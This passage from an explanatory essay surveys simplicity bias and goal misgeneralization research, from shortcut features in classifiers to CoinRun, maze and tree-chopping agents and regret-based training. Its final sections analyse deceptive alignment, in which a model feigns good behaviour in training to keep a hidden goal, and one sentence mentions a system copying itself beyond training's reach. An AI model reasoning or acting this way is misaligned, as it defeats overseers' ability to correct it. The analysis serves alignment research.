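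When training began from a network that already relied on the striped features, the final network kept some of that reliance but also used the simple feature. When the starting weights were at least half random, the final network used only the simple feature.

It is unclear how far these results extend beyond data built to produce them. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They give one for networks with a single hidden layer and establish that these networks have the bias. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that networks do not entirely ignore complex features when the simple ones predict the label only for certain subgroups. It also cites evidence that networks that rely on a spurious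 feature may still represent the intended one, since retraining only the final layer on data from the new distribution can recover it.

Real data also contain simple features that are partly right. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) describes networks for scientific infrared images, where spectral features are easy to read directly from the input. These features alone gave an average accuracy of 82.6% in training and 76.0% on test data. As training accuracy rose further, test accuracy stopped improving. The paper attributes this to the networks' reliance on easy features that were not robust enough.

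*Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) proposes a method that finds predictive features available in a network's early layers and suppresses them so that the network can learn more complex ones. A fixed bias towards complex features would be wrong on some datasets, where the simple feature is the best one, so the method sets the amount of suppression by measuring the error on new data.

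### Training a set of models to differ

A developer can train several models that fit the same data in different ways and pick one afterwards, instead of choosing between a simple and a complex solution in advance. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) do this in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* by training a set of models together and penalising any two that respond to the same changes in the input. The penalty for each pair is the dot product of the two models' input gradients, averaged over the training examples.

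In the linear example, if two models both have the weights (0.2, 0.4), the dot product of their weights is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.2. If one model has the weights (1, 0) and the other (0, 0.5), the dot product is zero, and each model uses a different feature. Both pairs fit the training data perfectly. The penalty doesn't guarantee this split, because other pairs that mix the features have negative dot products, which score even lower. Teney and colleagues also say they cannot guarantee that any model in the set will be robust.

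They tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph of an object. All four predicted the label in training. At test time, three of the four were random, so a model could do well only if it used the remaining one. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the best model in each set on each test:

| Training method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
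|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 models from different random weights | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| With a Jacobian penalty | 98.8 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 49.9 |
| With dropout | 98.7 | 54.8 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| 96 models trained to differ | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |
| Only this picture predictive in training | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

Without the penalty, all the models relied on the digit, and accuracy on the other pictures was at chance (50%). With the penalty, the set included models that relied on each of the other pictures as well as the digit, and their accuracy was fairly close to what the same architecture could reach when only the picture they relied on was predictive.

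Teney and colleagues also conclude that the ideas behind the usual penalties (smoothness, sparsity and small norms) are "sometimes detrimental". Their own comparisons support a milder conclusion, since the penalties mostly had little effect or helped a little, and none helped reliably. On the collages, the Jacobian penalty, which smooths the function, did not move the networks away from the digit. It did help on photographs of activities such as climbing, where the test pictures showed the same activities in different places. Average accuracy rose from 62.0 to 63.7%, and the best of 64 models reached 67.0%, almost the same as the 67.1% from training models to differ. In another experiment, they chose the models that did best on paintings and tested them on photographs from a separate collection. The Jacobian penalty lowered the score slightly, from 74.6 to 74.1, while an absolute-value penalty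 on the gradients raised it to 76.3 and training models to differ raised it to 79.7. The penalties in these comparisons acted on gradients and outputs, not directly on weights.

Teney and colleagues chose the best model by its performance on the test data, so its scores show what perfect selection could achieve. A developer would need other evidence to identify that model, such as a small set of labelled examples from the new circumstances, or an expert who inspects which parts of the image each model uses. The training data cannot supply this evidence. In the activity photographs, for example, the place predicts the label just as well as the person does, so the same pictures and labels could have been meant for a place-recognition task.

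In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the idea of training models to differ when adapting networks to new images without labels. The usual method adjusts a network to make its predictions on those images more confident. They ran one such method five times with different random seeds. The final uncertainty was almost the same each time, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Adapting several copies, keeping them different and combining their predictions improved accuracy by roughly 1 to 4% in their tests.

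### How much data it takes to leave a shortcut

A spurious feature that mispredicts some training examples can lose its advantage as the training set grows. In the two-part code of Marty and colleagues, the total code length is the length of the model plus the extra bits for each example.

Suppose three models are available for a task, with data from several hospitals. A spurious model takes 100 bits to describe and costs 0.30 extra bits per example. A robust model takes 400 bits and costs 0.05. An environment-specific model, which recognises the hospital from incidental marks, takes 2,400 bits and costs 0.01. These invented numbers give the following totals:

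| Training examples | Spurious | Robust | Environment-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 425 | 2,405 |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | 900 | 2,500 |
| 100,000 | 30,100 | 5,400 | 3,400 |

The robust model has the lowest total between 1,200 and 50,000 examples. Below that range, there are too few examples to offset its extra 300 bits over the spurious model. Above it, the small gain in accuracy from recognising the hospital outweighs the extra 2,000 bits, and the resulting model may fail at a new hospital. Collecting more data from the same hospitals therefore helps at first and then does harm.

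To test whether neural networks behave this way, Marty and colleagues built a benchmark from handwritten digits. The network has to decide whether a digit is below 5. Each image also has a colour, red or green, and belongs to one of two environments, in which the colours have opposite meanings. In some versions, the last column of pixels contains a watermark, one of K patterns found only in that image's environment. A network that has memorised all 2K patterns can identify the environment and then use the colour to get the label.

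Scenario A, one of two studied in detail, has no watermark, and three quarters of its images come from one environment. Colour alone therefore predicts the label correctly 75% of the time and leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per example, while reading the digit perfectly leaves none. With few examples the network relied on colour, and with more it switched to the digit.

Scenario B has equal numbers of images from the two environments, so colour alone doesn't help predict the label. In addition, 15% of the labels are flipped, so a model that reads the digits perfectly still has a loss of about 0.61 bits per example. A model that can identify all 100 watermarks can use the colour to predict even the flipped labels, because the colours were assigned after the flip. The network relied on the digit most at intermediate amounts of data, and with more data it switched to the combination of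 watermark and colour.

Predicting where these switches happen requires a length in bits for each model. Marty and colleagues measure it by how quickly a network learns the feature, using a method called prequential coding. They train a network on the first few examples, count the bits it needs to record the next ones, add those to the training set, and repeat. The model's length is the total number of bits spent above the final cost per example:

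length = Σ (cost of example i when it arrives − final cost per example).

If the excess starts at one bit and halves every 100 examples, the length is about 144 bits. If it halves every 1,000 examples, the length is about ten times greater. By this measure, a model is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

The researchers measured each feature's description length by training networks on data in which only that feature predicted the label. They used these lengths to calculate the amount of data at which the model with the shortest total description should change. They then compared this with the amount at which networks trained on the full task switched the feature they relied on most, which they identified by shuffling each feature in the test images and recording the drop in accuracy. Across all versions of the task, the predicted and measured transitions had a correlation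 of 0.976. As expected, networks switched to the digit with less data when the colour was less reliable, while a larger set of watermarks delayed the switch away from it. The networks changed more gradually than the theory predicts, and used both features around each transition.

The correlation is impressive, but less surprising given how the description lengths are measured. They come from training the same kind of network on each feature separately, so the theory uses how quickly a network learns each feature alone to predict what it will learn when the features compete. This does not show that the feature with the shortest description in some general language wins.

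In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, the unreliable simple feature leaves 10% of the labels undetermined, or 0.1 bits per example, for a total of 4,000 bits over 40,000 examples. A rule based on one seven-stripe feature needs a direction in a 50-dimensional space and six cuts, which take only about 560 bits at ten bits per number. An ideal compressor using this code should therefore have switched to the stripes long before the 40,000th example, but the networks did not switch. This could still fit the account of Marty and colleagues if stripes are slow to learn and the rule therefore has a long code by their measure, but nobody seems to have checked.

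Their benchmark also uses small networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because estimating one length requires training many networks from scratch. The theory compares models that each rely on a separate set of features, while real tasks usually have many partly predictive features that interact. Marty and colleagues suggest that training on broad data beforehand could shorten the robust model, since a network that already represents the relevant features needs fewer examples to use them. In the invented example, if the robust model shrank from 400 bits to 150, its range would start at 200 examples instead of 1,200.

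### More examples and different examples

The range of data sizes exists only because the models differ in how well they fit. If two solutions fit equally well, as the two goals did in the mazes with red doors, more data of the same kind never changes a preference for the simpler one. Teney and colleagues likewise conclude from the theory of causation that even infinite data from the training distribution cannot show whether the label "bird" refers to the bird or to the blue sky behind it.

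Training examples on which the two solutions disagree can rule out any solution that uses the spurious feature. In the linear example with an intended feature of size 1 and a spurious one of size 2, fitting the original data requires only that w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. If we add a single training example in which the spurious feature has the wrong sign, a perfect fit also requires w₁ − 2w₂ = 1, and the only weights that satisfy both equations are (1, 0).

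With a penalty, the fit need not be perfect, and the result depends on how common the counterexamples are. Suppose training minimises the average squared error plus λ(w₁² + w₂²). The table gives the output for a label of 1 when the spurious feature has the wrong sign, so a positive number is a correct answer:

| Share of counterexamples in training | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.60 | −0.59 |
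| 1 in 1,000 | −0.21 | −0.54 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.62 | −0.20 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.95 | 0.63 |

One counterexample in 100 is enough to correct the answer at the weaker setting but not at the stronger one, where the model is penalised less for ignoring the rare counterexamples than for using the smaller feature. With a stronger simplicity bias, it therefore takes more counterexamples to correct the model's reliance on the shortcut.

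Counterexamples may also take a long time to have their effect. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studies the same kind of two-feature model, with a core feature of strength β_c and a spurious one of strength β_s that agrees with the label in a share α of the examples. The spurious feature has the advantage when

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

Under the same condition, the spurious feature's weight also grows faster at the start of gradient descent from zero weights. With strengths of 2 and 1, the condition holds whenever α exceeds 75%, so the model starts out relying more on the spurious feature even if a fifth of the examples contradict it. Without a penalty, long enough training would still end at (1, 0), but developers often stop earlier.

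A large network can also deal with counterexamples by memorising them. The networks trained on data with one unreliable simple feature and 49 reliable striped ones apparently memorised most of the examples that the simple feature could not classify. Counterexamples therefore work best when they are varied and numerous enough that learning the intended feature is easier than storing them one by one.

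Useful examples are easier to find with several models that fit the training data in different ways, because they are the examples on which the models disagree. For instance, the linear models with weights (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) agree on every training example but give opposite answers whenever the spurious feature has the wrong sign. A person can choose between the two models by labelling one such input.

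## Agents that learn a proxy goal

Classifiers often rely on the feature that is easier to use, even when it is the wrong one. Premise 3 holds only if training selects goals in the same way, and agents differ from classifiers in ways that could matter. Their rewards are often rare, an action can have effects many steps later, and an agent's actions partly determine what it learns from next.

### The coin at the end of the level

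CoinRun is an arcade game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on it by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when reward follows them. The agent's only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The 100,000 training levels differed in other ways, so the agent could not just memorise a series of moves and had to learn to handle obstacles in general.

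When the experimenters put the coin in random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles. But the coin had some influence, because the agent missed it less often than it would have if it could not see the coin and touched it only by accident.

When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the tests, and a larger share helped further. These levels work like the counterexamples that corrected the linear classifier.

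Counterexamples only help, though, if following the proxy earns the agent less reward. In another game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which in training was always in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. As the region grew, the mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large, probably because heading for the corner still brings the mouse close to the cheese when the cheese is nearby.

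Besides being simpler, a proxy can be easier to learn because the agent makes progress on it more often. Langosco and colleagues suggest this is why an agent learned to collect keys in a maze where only opening chests earned reward and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so a key was nearly always worth having. In the tests there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the screen displays in a corner. A simplicity penalty would not remove this advantage of the proxy, because it doesn't change how often the agent makes progress on each goal.

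In CoinRun, the same training produced two different proxies in one agent, "reach the wall" and "move right". The training method uses an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward, and the two share most of one network. The critic's predictions were highest next to the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. If the actor had learned the critic's proxy, it would have stopped at the wall, but it carried on to the right all 114 times it got there.

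### A goal that became more complex

Shah and colleagues, who described the agent that followed a companion bot, also studied one that never stopped training. The agent moves around a grid and earns reward for each tree it chops down. Trees grow back, but more slowly when fewer are left, so the best policy is to leave them alone when they are scarce.

At first the agent moved at random, and about ten trees were usually standing. As it learned to chop, its reward rose and the number of trees fell. It still went after trees when only one to three were left, and in most of the 256 copies of the environment it destroyed them all. After a long period with almost no reward, it stopped chopping when trees were that scarce, and the trees recovered. In the end it chopped only when there were seven or more trees.

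The final rule is more complex than the original one because it needs a count and a threshold. While the agent was still clumsy, every improvement in its chopping increased its reward, and nothing in its experience counted against the simpler rule. Training shifted the agent to the more complex rule because chopping everything had started to reduce its reward. The compression account predicts the same kind of switch, since a longer model becomes preferable once the shorter one makes enough errors.

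In this case the agent's own behaviour produced the counterexamples, so it did the damage before it could learn from them. When Shah and colleagues changed the environment so that trees could not regrow once none were left, the agent drove them extinct and could never recover. A forum post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, uses this result to argue that continual learning does not remove the problem. On its account, every action is a kind of test, with all earlier experience as the training data, and a single action can end the learning, as when a system copies itself to a server where training cannot change it. The tree result is hard to check because, as *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024) notes, there is no public code for it.

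A learned goal can also lie between the proxy and the intended one. In another grid from Shah and colleagues, the agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. A shield earns no points but destroys the next monster that attacks, so shields are useful only while monsters are around. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after destroying all the monsters, though fewer than if it had always preferred shields to apples. Training on 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters, solved the problem.

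### Colour, shape and the random seed

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This looks like a preference for the simpler feature, since each pixel has a colour, but a shape has to be worked out from several pixels.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with the original test. The program shrank each picture from 512 pixels a side to 64 before the agent received it, which made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. The researchers built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible and the colours were pure. This cut a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes, so they could train over 1,000 agents. Within each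 experiment, the agents differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the training levels.

Most of the first 100 agents, trained on a yellow line, preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green instead of red, many preferred the line and others preferred the gem. It is hard to see why shape should matter more when the line is green than when it is red.

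The explanation is that computers store each pixel's colour as three brightness values, or channels, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel. If it uses only the green channel, then on a black background a green line looks exactly like the yellow line it trained on, and a red line is invisible. An apparent preference for shape can thus be a preference for one colour channel.

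To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red and a green line. Roughly equal numbers preferred each colour, and many had no strong preference. If the channel explained everything, the agents that preferred the green line should also have preferred the yellow gem to the red line. This was only partly true, as the preference between the lines explained 56% of the variation in the preference between the gem and the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the gem, so it had apparently learned something about shape.

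Ramanauskas and Şimşek also expected agents trained on a red line against a black background to generalise correctly, because the line appears in only one colour channel and so the agents had no choice of channel. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly. This result has no explanation so far.

A search for rare behaviour among 512 agents trained on a white line found just one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Another agent did worse than random movement when the lines were pure red, green or blue.

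Simplicity therefore predicts some of what these agents learned. It explains why they often relied on colour rather than shape, but the red and green channels are about equally easy to use, and which one an agent relied on depended on the random seed. A developer who trains one large model sees the result of only one seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that a finding about one trained model might not hold if the model were retrained with a different seed.

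### Choosing the levels where the agent does worst

If a few levels that separate the proxy from the intended goal can correct an agent, a training method could search for such levels and use them more often. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a method that does this without using any information about what the proxy is, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still do badly on the intended goal. When the cheese in a maze is in its usual corner, going to the corner and going to the cheese are the same thing, but when the cheese is elsewhere, the level is usually distinguishing.

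Ordinary training maximises the average return, where the return is the total reward with later rewards counting slightly less. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, meaning that pursuing the proxy there earns less than the best possible return. An agent that always pursues the proxy does as well as possible in the other 99%, so its average is at most 0.01 below the best. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the optimum, it may produce this agent. If 90% of the levels in deployment are distinguishing and the agent loses 0.8 in each, its average there is 0.72 below the best.

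Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their theorem shows only that ordinary training can produce an agent that pursues the proxy goal. Whether this happens depends on the inductive bias.

The alternative uses regret:

regret in a level = best possible return in that level − the agent's return.

An adversary, another part of the training program, chooses the mix of levels with the highest average regret, and the agent learns to minimise this regret. The agent that always pursues the proxy now fails badly, because the adversary can choose a mix made up entirely of levels in which that agent loses 0.8. By a second theorem, an agent whose maximum regret is within 0.01 of the optimum loses at most 0.01 on any mix of the available levels.

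The adversary's use of regret instead of low reward matters because a level can also have low reward when it is impossible to solve. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the adversary look for levels with the lowest return, about 80% of the levels it stored were mazes where walls blocked all access to the cheese, and the agents learned very little. These mazes cause no regret, because no agent could have done better.

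The experiments tested two practical versions. In level replay, the program samples levels from the ordinary mix, estimates the regret in each, and stores those with the highest regret for training. Level editing does the same but also makes altered copies of the stored levels, for example by adding a wall. In the main experiments, these edits could make more distinguishing levels from existing ones but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

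Both versions need an estimate of the best possible return in each level. The practical estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved so far in that level. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the exact value, which is feasible in small mazes.

In the first of three tasks, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish. In the third, the agent had to collect keys and open chests. The share of distinguishing levels in the ordinary mix ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with separate runs at zero and 100%.

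- Ordinary training learned the proxy until the share reached about 10% in the corner and key tasks. In the dish task, 1% was enough.
- With 1% in the corner task, all the regret methods learned the intended goal, and some did so with less. Level replay with the practical estimate was generally the weakest of them.
- Level editing with exact regret did well in all three tasks at every share above zero.
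- Level editing with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training in the key task.

The last failure came from a poor estimate of regret. The distinguishing levels had ten keys and only three chests, so the agent was unlikely to get a high return in them by chance. The highest return so far was therefore well below the best possible return, which made the estimate too low.

Agents that failed on the distinguishing levels still did well on the ordinary ones and scored highly when judged by the proxy, so they had not lost their skills. Longer training helped a little. In the dish task, when distinguishing levels made up 1 in 1,000 training levels, agents given ordinary training gradually stopped following the proxy as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most of the regret methods achieved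 in 200 million.

When the ordinary mix contained no distinguishing levels, the main versions of the method had none to amplify. Level editing still succeeded when the researchers allowed it to move the cheese to a random place. So the method doesn't require anyone to name the proxy, but the level generator must be able to produce situations where the proxy fails, and the reward must be correct in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be least reliable in such rare cases.

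The guarantee is also weaker if the agent cannot see everything relevant about a level. If two levels look the same but require different actions, some regret is unavoidable. The adversary can then concentrate on those levels, leaving the agent with little training on others where its regret is lower but could still be reduced.

### What makes a goal simple

A goal could be simple because it takes few bits to specify, because the agent can easily detect it in its input, or because pursuing it needs only a simple policy. *Simplicity-Bias Research Project*, an early-stage research plan, makes a related distinction between how hard a property is to express in terms of the input and how hard it is for a network to build a mechanism that detects the property and uses it to earn reward. It proposes measuring the first with mathematical logic and the second with singular learning theory. It leaves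 open whether results for classifiers will transfer to agents that learn from reward.

These senses of simplicity disagree about the experiments above. A rough comparison looks like this:

| Intended goal and proxy | Length in words | Detection in the input | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin, or move right | Similar | Moving right doesn't require finding the coin | Moving right is simpler |
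| Reach the cheese, or reach the dish | Equal | The dish is easier | Equal |
| Most wood in the long run, or most wood now | Similar | Similar | Wood now is simpler |

In all three cases, the length of the goal in words would not have predicted what the agents learned first. The tree example shows most clearly how a goal can differ from the policy that pursues it. "Get as much wood as possible in the long run" is short, but it requires an agent to count trees and hold back. One could even say that the agent's goal was long-run wood all along, and that only its policy became more complex once it learned how chopping affects regrowth. Shah and colleagues attribute goals by behaviour, so they count the change as a change of goal.

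The dish provides the best evidence that ease of detection affects which goal an agent learns, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied how easy it was to detect. Their agents received the maze as a stack of grids, each marking one kind of object. The cheese had one grid, and in the main experiments the dish had six identical ones. When the dish had only one grid, all the methods learned the intended goal fairly well, even with few distinguishing levels. Extra grids made ordinary training much more likely to produce the proxy goal, but had little effect on the regret methods. The two goals and the policies needed to achieve them were the same throughout.

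Extra copies might have this effect because, as with two weights for one signal, minimising the sum of squared weights spreads the response evenly over all the inputs that carry the signal. If the dish and the cheese are always in the same place, six sevenths of a linear model's response comes from the dish. Gradient descent from zero weights reaches the same solution without a penalty. Weight decay would therefore not correct the preference for the dish, and an absolute-value penalty would be the same however the response was divided between the dish and the cheese.

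This supports premise 3, since changing only the inductive bias changed which goal the agents pursued. It counts against premise 2, because the bias was unrelated to which object the designers cared about.

### Simplicity penalties compared with regret

A simplicity penalty can favour a proxy goal while regret training favours the intended one. Suppose training minimises the average loss of return plus a simplicity penalty, and the penalty is 0.04 higher for the intended goal's policy than for the proxy's. If the proxy's policy loses 0.8 in each level that distinguishes the two goals, training favours the intended goal only when such levels make up more than 5% of training. At 1%, it favours the proxy. If the adversary in regret training raises the share from 1% to 50%, the proxy's policy loses 0.4 on average, which is ten times the difference in penalty, so training favours the intended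 goal. Doubling the strength of the penalty would raise the threshold from 5% to 10%.

A simplicity penalty would help if the proxy were more complex than the intended goal, even without levels that distinguish the two. This is its main advantage over regret training, which needs such levels. But the penalty helps only when the intended goal is simpler by the penalty's measure, and a developer without such levels has no behavioural test of whether it is.

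Langosco and colleagues, Ramanauskas and Şimşek, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed the levels, the input, the random seed or the training objective, but none of them varied a simplicity penalty such as weight decay. Their results therefore don't show whether stronger weight decay would make the CoinRun agent more or less likely to run past the coin.

Better performance on new levels would not settle this either because, as Ngo and colleagues point out, an agent can also use better skills to pursue a wrong goal. A penalty could make the CoinRun agent better at dodging unfamiliar obstacles on its way to the wall, which would raise its score in every level with the coin at the end. An informative test would compare several strengths of weight decay, with many random seeds for each, on levels where the coin is somewhere else. A similar test with colour and shape would be fairly quick in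 the simplified maze of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, where a run takes 40 minutes.

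## Whether regularisation would remove a hidden goal

Moving the coin shows whether an agent has learned to reach the coin or the end of the level. The same test could fail to reveal the goal of a deceptively aligned model, which behaves well only to serve a hidden goal. Such a model would collect the coin wherever it was, as long as it believed that it was still in training. Its training behaviour is perfect whatever its goal, so only the inductive bias can select against that goal, not more data or better-chosen levels. This makes deceptive alignment the hardest case for premise 3, the claim that selection for simplicity also acts on goals.

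### Three reasons for perfect behaviour

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk from 2022, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger imagines training so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its designers want. Three kinds of model could pass it:

- An internally aligned model contains the intended goal itself.
- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the designers want and doing it. It contains a pointer, a short instruction that picks out the designers' wishes within the model's knowledge of the world.
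- A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal and knows that it is in training. It does what the designers want so that training will leave its goal alone until it can pursue it.

Hubinger compares them to three people who follow the Bible faithfully: Jesus, who shares God's values; Luther, who studies the text in order to obey it; and Pascal, who mainly wants to stay out of hell.

Which kind of model training produces may depend on path dependence, the extent to which the final model depends on the order in which it learned things. If path dependence is high, Hubinger expects a model to pick up rough proxies early, such as running to the right, and then to learn about the world faster than its proxies improve, until it knows much more about what the designers want than its proxies reflect. Correcting the proxies takes many small steps with diminishing returns, and so does getting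 a pointer to what the designers want exactly right. For example, a duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a simple pointer to its mother, which fails if it sees a person first. Hubinger argues that turning the proxies into long-term goals takes one short step, after which the model uses everything it knows about training to do well in it. That step may be longer than he suggests, because the model must first be able to plan far beyond the current task.

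If path dependence is low, training reaches much the same solution by any route, and the inductive bias determines which solution that is. Hubinger leans slightly towards thinking that path dependence is low, partly because of grokking, where networks end up with the exact rule whatever they did earlier in training. Regularisation should also matter most when path dependence is low.

### What each kind of model has to store

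For the case of low path dependence, Hubinger divides a model into a world model (its knowledge), an optimiser (its procedure for finding actions that achieve a goal) and an objective. Its description length is then roughly

L(world model) + L(optimiser) + L(objective).

All three kinds of model need the same knowledge and planning skill, so only the last term differs. The internally aligned model has to store the whole intended goal, the corrigibly aligned one has to store an accurate pointer to it, and the deceptively aligned one can store the simplest possible long-term goal. Suppose these take 500, 100 and 20 bits. Training for something more complicated would raise the first two numbers and leave the third at 20. Hubinger concludes that simplicity favours deception whenever the intended goal is complicated enough. For a very simple training goal, such as predicting text, the advantage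 could disappear, and he guesses that models trained only on prediction will not be deceptive.

Speed bias, a preference for solutions that need little computation when run, works against deception. A model whose goal is to make paperclips has to work out that pleasing its designers serves that goal before it can start on the task, while an internally aligned model can start at once. Hubinger doubts that this will help much, because larger models do better by using more computation. He also cites double descent as evidence that selecting for speed makes models generalise badly. Overall, he guesses that training favours deceptive models by default.

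One objection to the claim about simplicity is that a deceptively aligned model also has to know what its designers want in order to do it. If its world model contains a pointer to their wishes, an aligned model can use the same pointer as its objective. That objective is about as short as "make paperclips", so most of the difference in length between the two goals disappears.

Hubinger answers by distinguishing a network's weights from its activations, the values it calculates while it runs. The deceptive model can work out what its designers want during each run, so this knowledge takes up no room in the weights. In the extreme case, the weights might store a world model that is little more than the laws of physics, and the network would calculate everything else. An aligned model would then have no stored concept of its designers' wishes to point to, so it would have to store a full specification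 of them. The deceptive model would derive those wishes as it would any other fact its plans required.

This answer is consistent, but it requires a simplicity bias so strong, and limits on computation so loose, that the network stores almost nothing it could derive. Large language models store a great deal, and can usually describe what their developers want without deriving it from first principles. For such models the objection seems right, and the difference in length depends on how easily each stored concept can serve as a goal.

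### A goal that makes no difference to the loss

Once a model is deceptively aligned, it behaves the same in training whether its goal is gold coins, stamps or paperclips, so its training loss no longer depends on the goal. Hubinger infers that gradient descent then stops changing the goal, except for updates from regularisation, which he mentions in passing.

That exception leads to an argument for the opposite conclusion. Suppose a model has a hidden goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and a goal of making staples would be slightly simpler to represent. Both goals produce the same behaviour in training, so the loss doesn't favour either one, while regularisation pushes the model towards staples. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes the same effect, saying that the content of a hidden goal is free to "float around", and credits the observation to Katja Grace.

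The drift need not stop at staples. The model's reasoning has the form

hidden goal → do what training rewards → good behaviour.

A model whose goal was to do what training rewards would behave the same way in training as a model with a hidden goal, but without first having to work out that this behaviour serves another goal. If regularisation removes whatever is unnecessary, it should eventually remove the hidden goal, leaving a model that has the goal it was pretending to have. If the reward is faulty, that model would pursue the faulty reward, which is still a problem but a different one.

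The prospect of drift could also affect whether a model pretends. Carlsmith points out that a model whose goal is to make paperclips gains little by behaving well if training will change its goal to staples anyway. But the staple model would face the same problem. If it didn't pretend either, it would score badly and training wouldn't produce it, so the paperclip model could safely pretend. Carlsmith doesn't try to resolve this circularity, but guesses that a model which expected its goal to drift like this would not pretend.

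### What weight decay could remove

The drift argument treats regularisation as a general pressure towards simplicity. Weight decay, the usual form, does something more specific. In a common version, each training step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, the factor is 0.99999. If nothing else acts on a weight, then after 100,000 steps it has shrunk to

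0.99999^100,000 ≈ 0.37,

or 37% of its original size. After 300,000 steps, 5% is left. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which slows the decay. If the rate falls steadily to zero over 100,000 steps, the weight keeps 61% of its size. Even a completely unused goal could therefore survive a fairly long training run in weakened form.

A hidden goal still lowers the loss, whatever its content, because the model behaves well only in order to protect it. If weight decay weakened the goal so much that the model stopped behaving well, the loss would rise and gradient descent would strengthen the goal again.

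Weight decay can therefore remove a goal the model is using only if another circuit comes to produce the same behaviour. Carlsmith mentions one way this could happen. A model might store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it from the goal each time. Once the stored conclusion produces the good behaviour on its own, gradient descent could keep it and remove the goal that led to it.

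A small example shows when decay would favour such a change. Suppose that information about what training rewards can reach the model's actions by two routes. The direct route has one weight, w. The detour through the hidden goal has two weights in a row, u and v. The model behaves correctly whenever

w + uv = 1.

Using only the detour gives a penalty of at least u² + v² = 2, while using only the direct route gives w² = 1. Shifting any of the contribution from the detour to the direct route lowers the total penalty, so the solution with the smallest penalty has no detour. If the information instead enters the direct route at half strength, correct behaviour requires w/2 + uv = 1, and the penalty is smallest at w = 0.5 and uv = 0.75. The direct route then contributes a quarter of the required total and the hidden goal contributes the rest, and decay does not reduce the hidden goal's share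 any further.

In the first version, weight decay does what the drift argument predicts. In the second, the hidden goal still mostly determines the model's behaviour, because the honest route needs a large weight to carry a faint signal. Gning and Dohmatob's faint core feature had the same problem. Decay would also shift the model's reliance from an honest circuit to a deceptive one if the deceptive one needed smaller weights. A real model has far more than three weights, and which of its routes would need smaller ones is an open question.

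### Where the drift could stop

Even if regularisation favours shorter descriptions, a model's goal may still be misaligned when it stops drifting. To make "do what training rewards" its final goal, a model needs a pointer to the training objective, and that pointer may be longer than the description of the simplest misaligned goal. The model's goal would then drift from making paperclips to making staples to something simpler still, and stop there. After that, pretending to be aligned would preserve the goal after all.

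The step between the hidden goal and good performance in training may also need no storage. A model that can plan and has the goal of making paperclips will work out that it should do well in training. Replacing the paperclip goal with a stored goal of doing well in training swaps one goal for another, so the description may not get any shorter. And if the stored version of what the designers want is slightly wrong, a model that works it out afresh each time will make fewer mistakes, so reasoning from the hidden goal would give a lower loss.

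A hidden goal might also persist because the model already has the concept it uses. A model trained on a large part of the internet has concepts of paperclips, staples, honesty and reward. A goal that uses one of them needs little beyond a link to it, so thousands of goals may add about the same amount of complexity, and regularisation would barely favour one over another.

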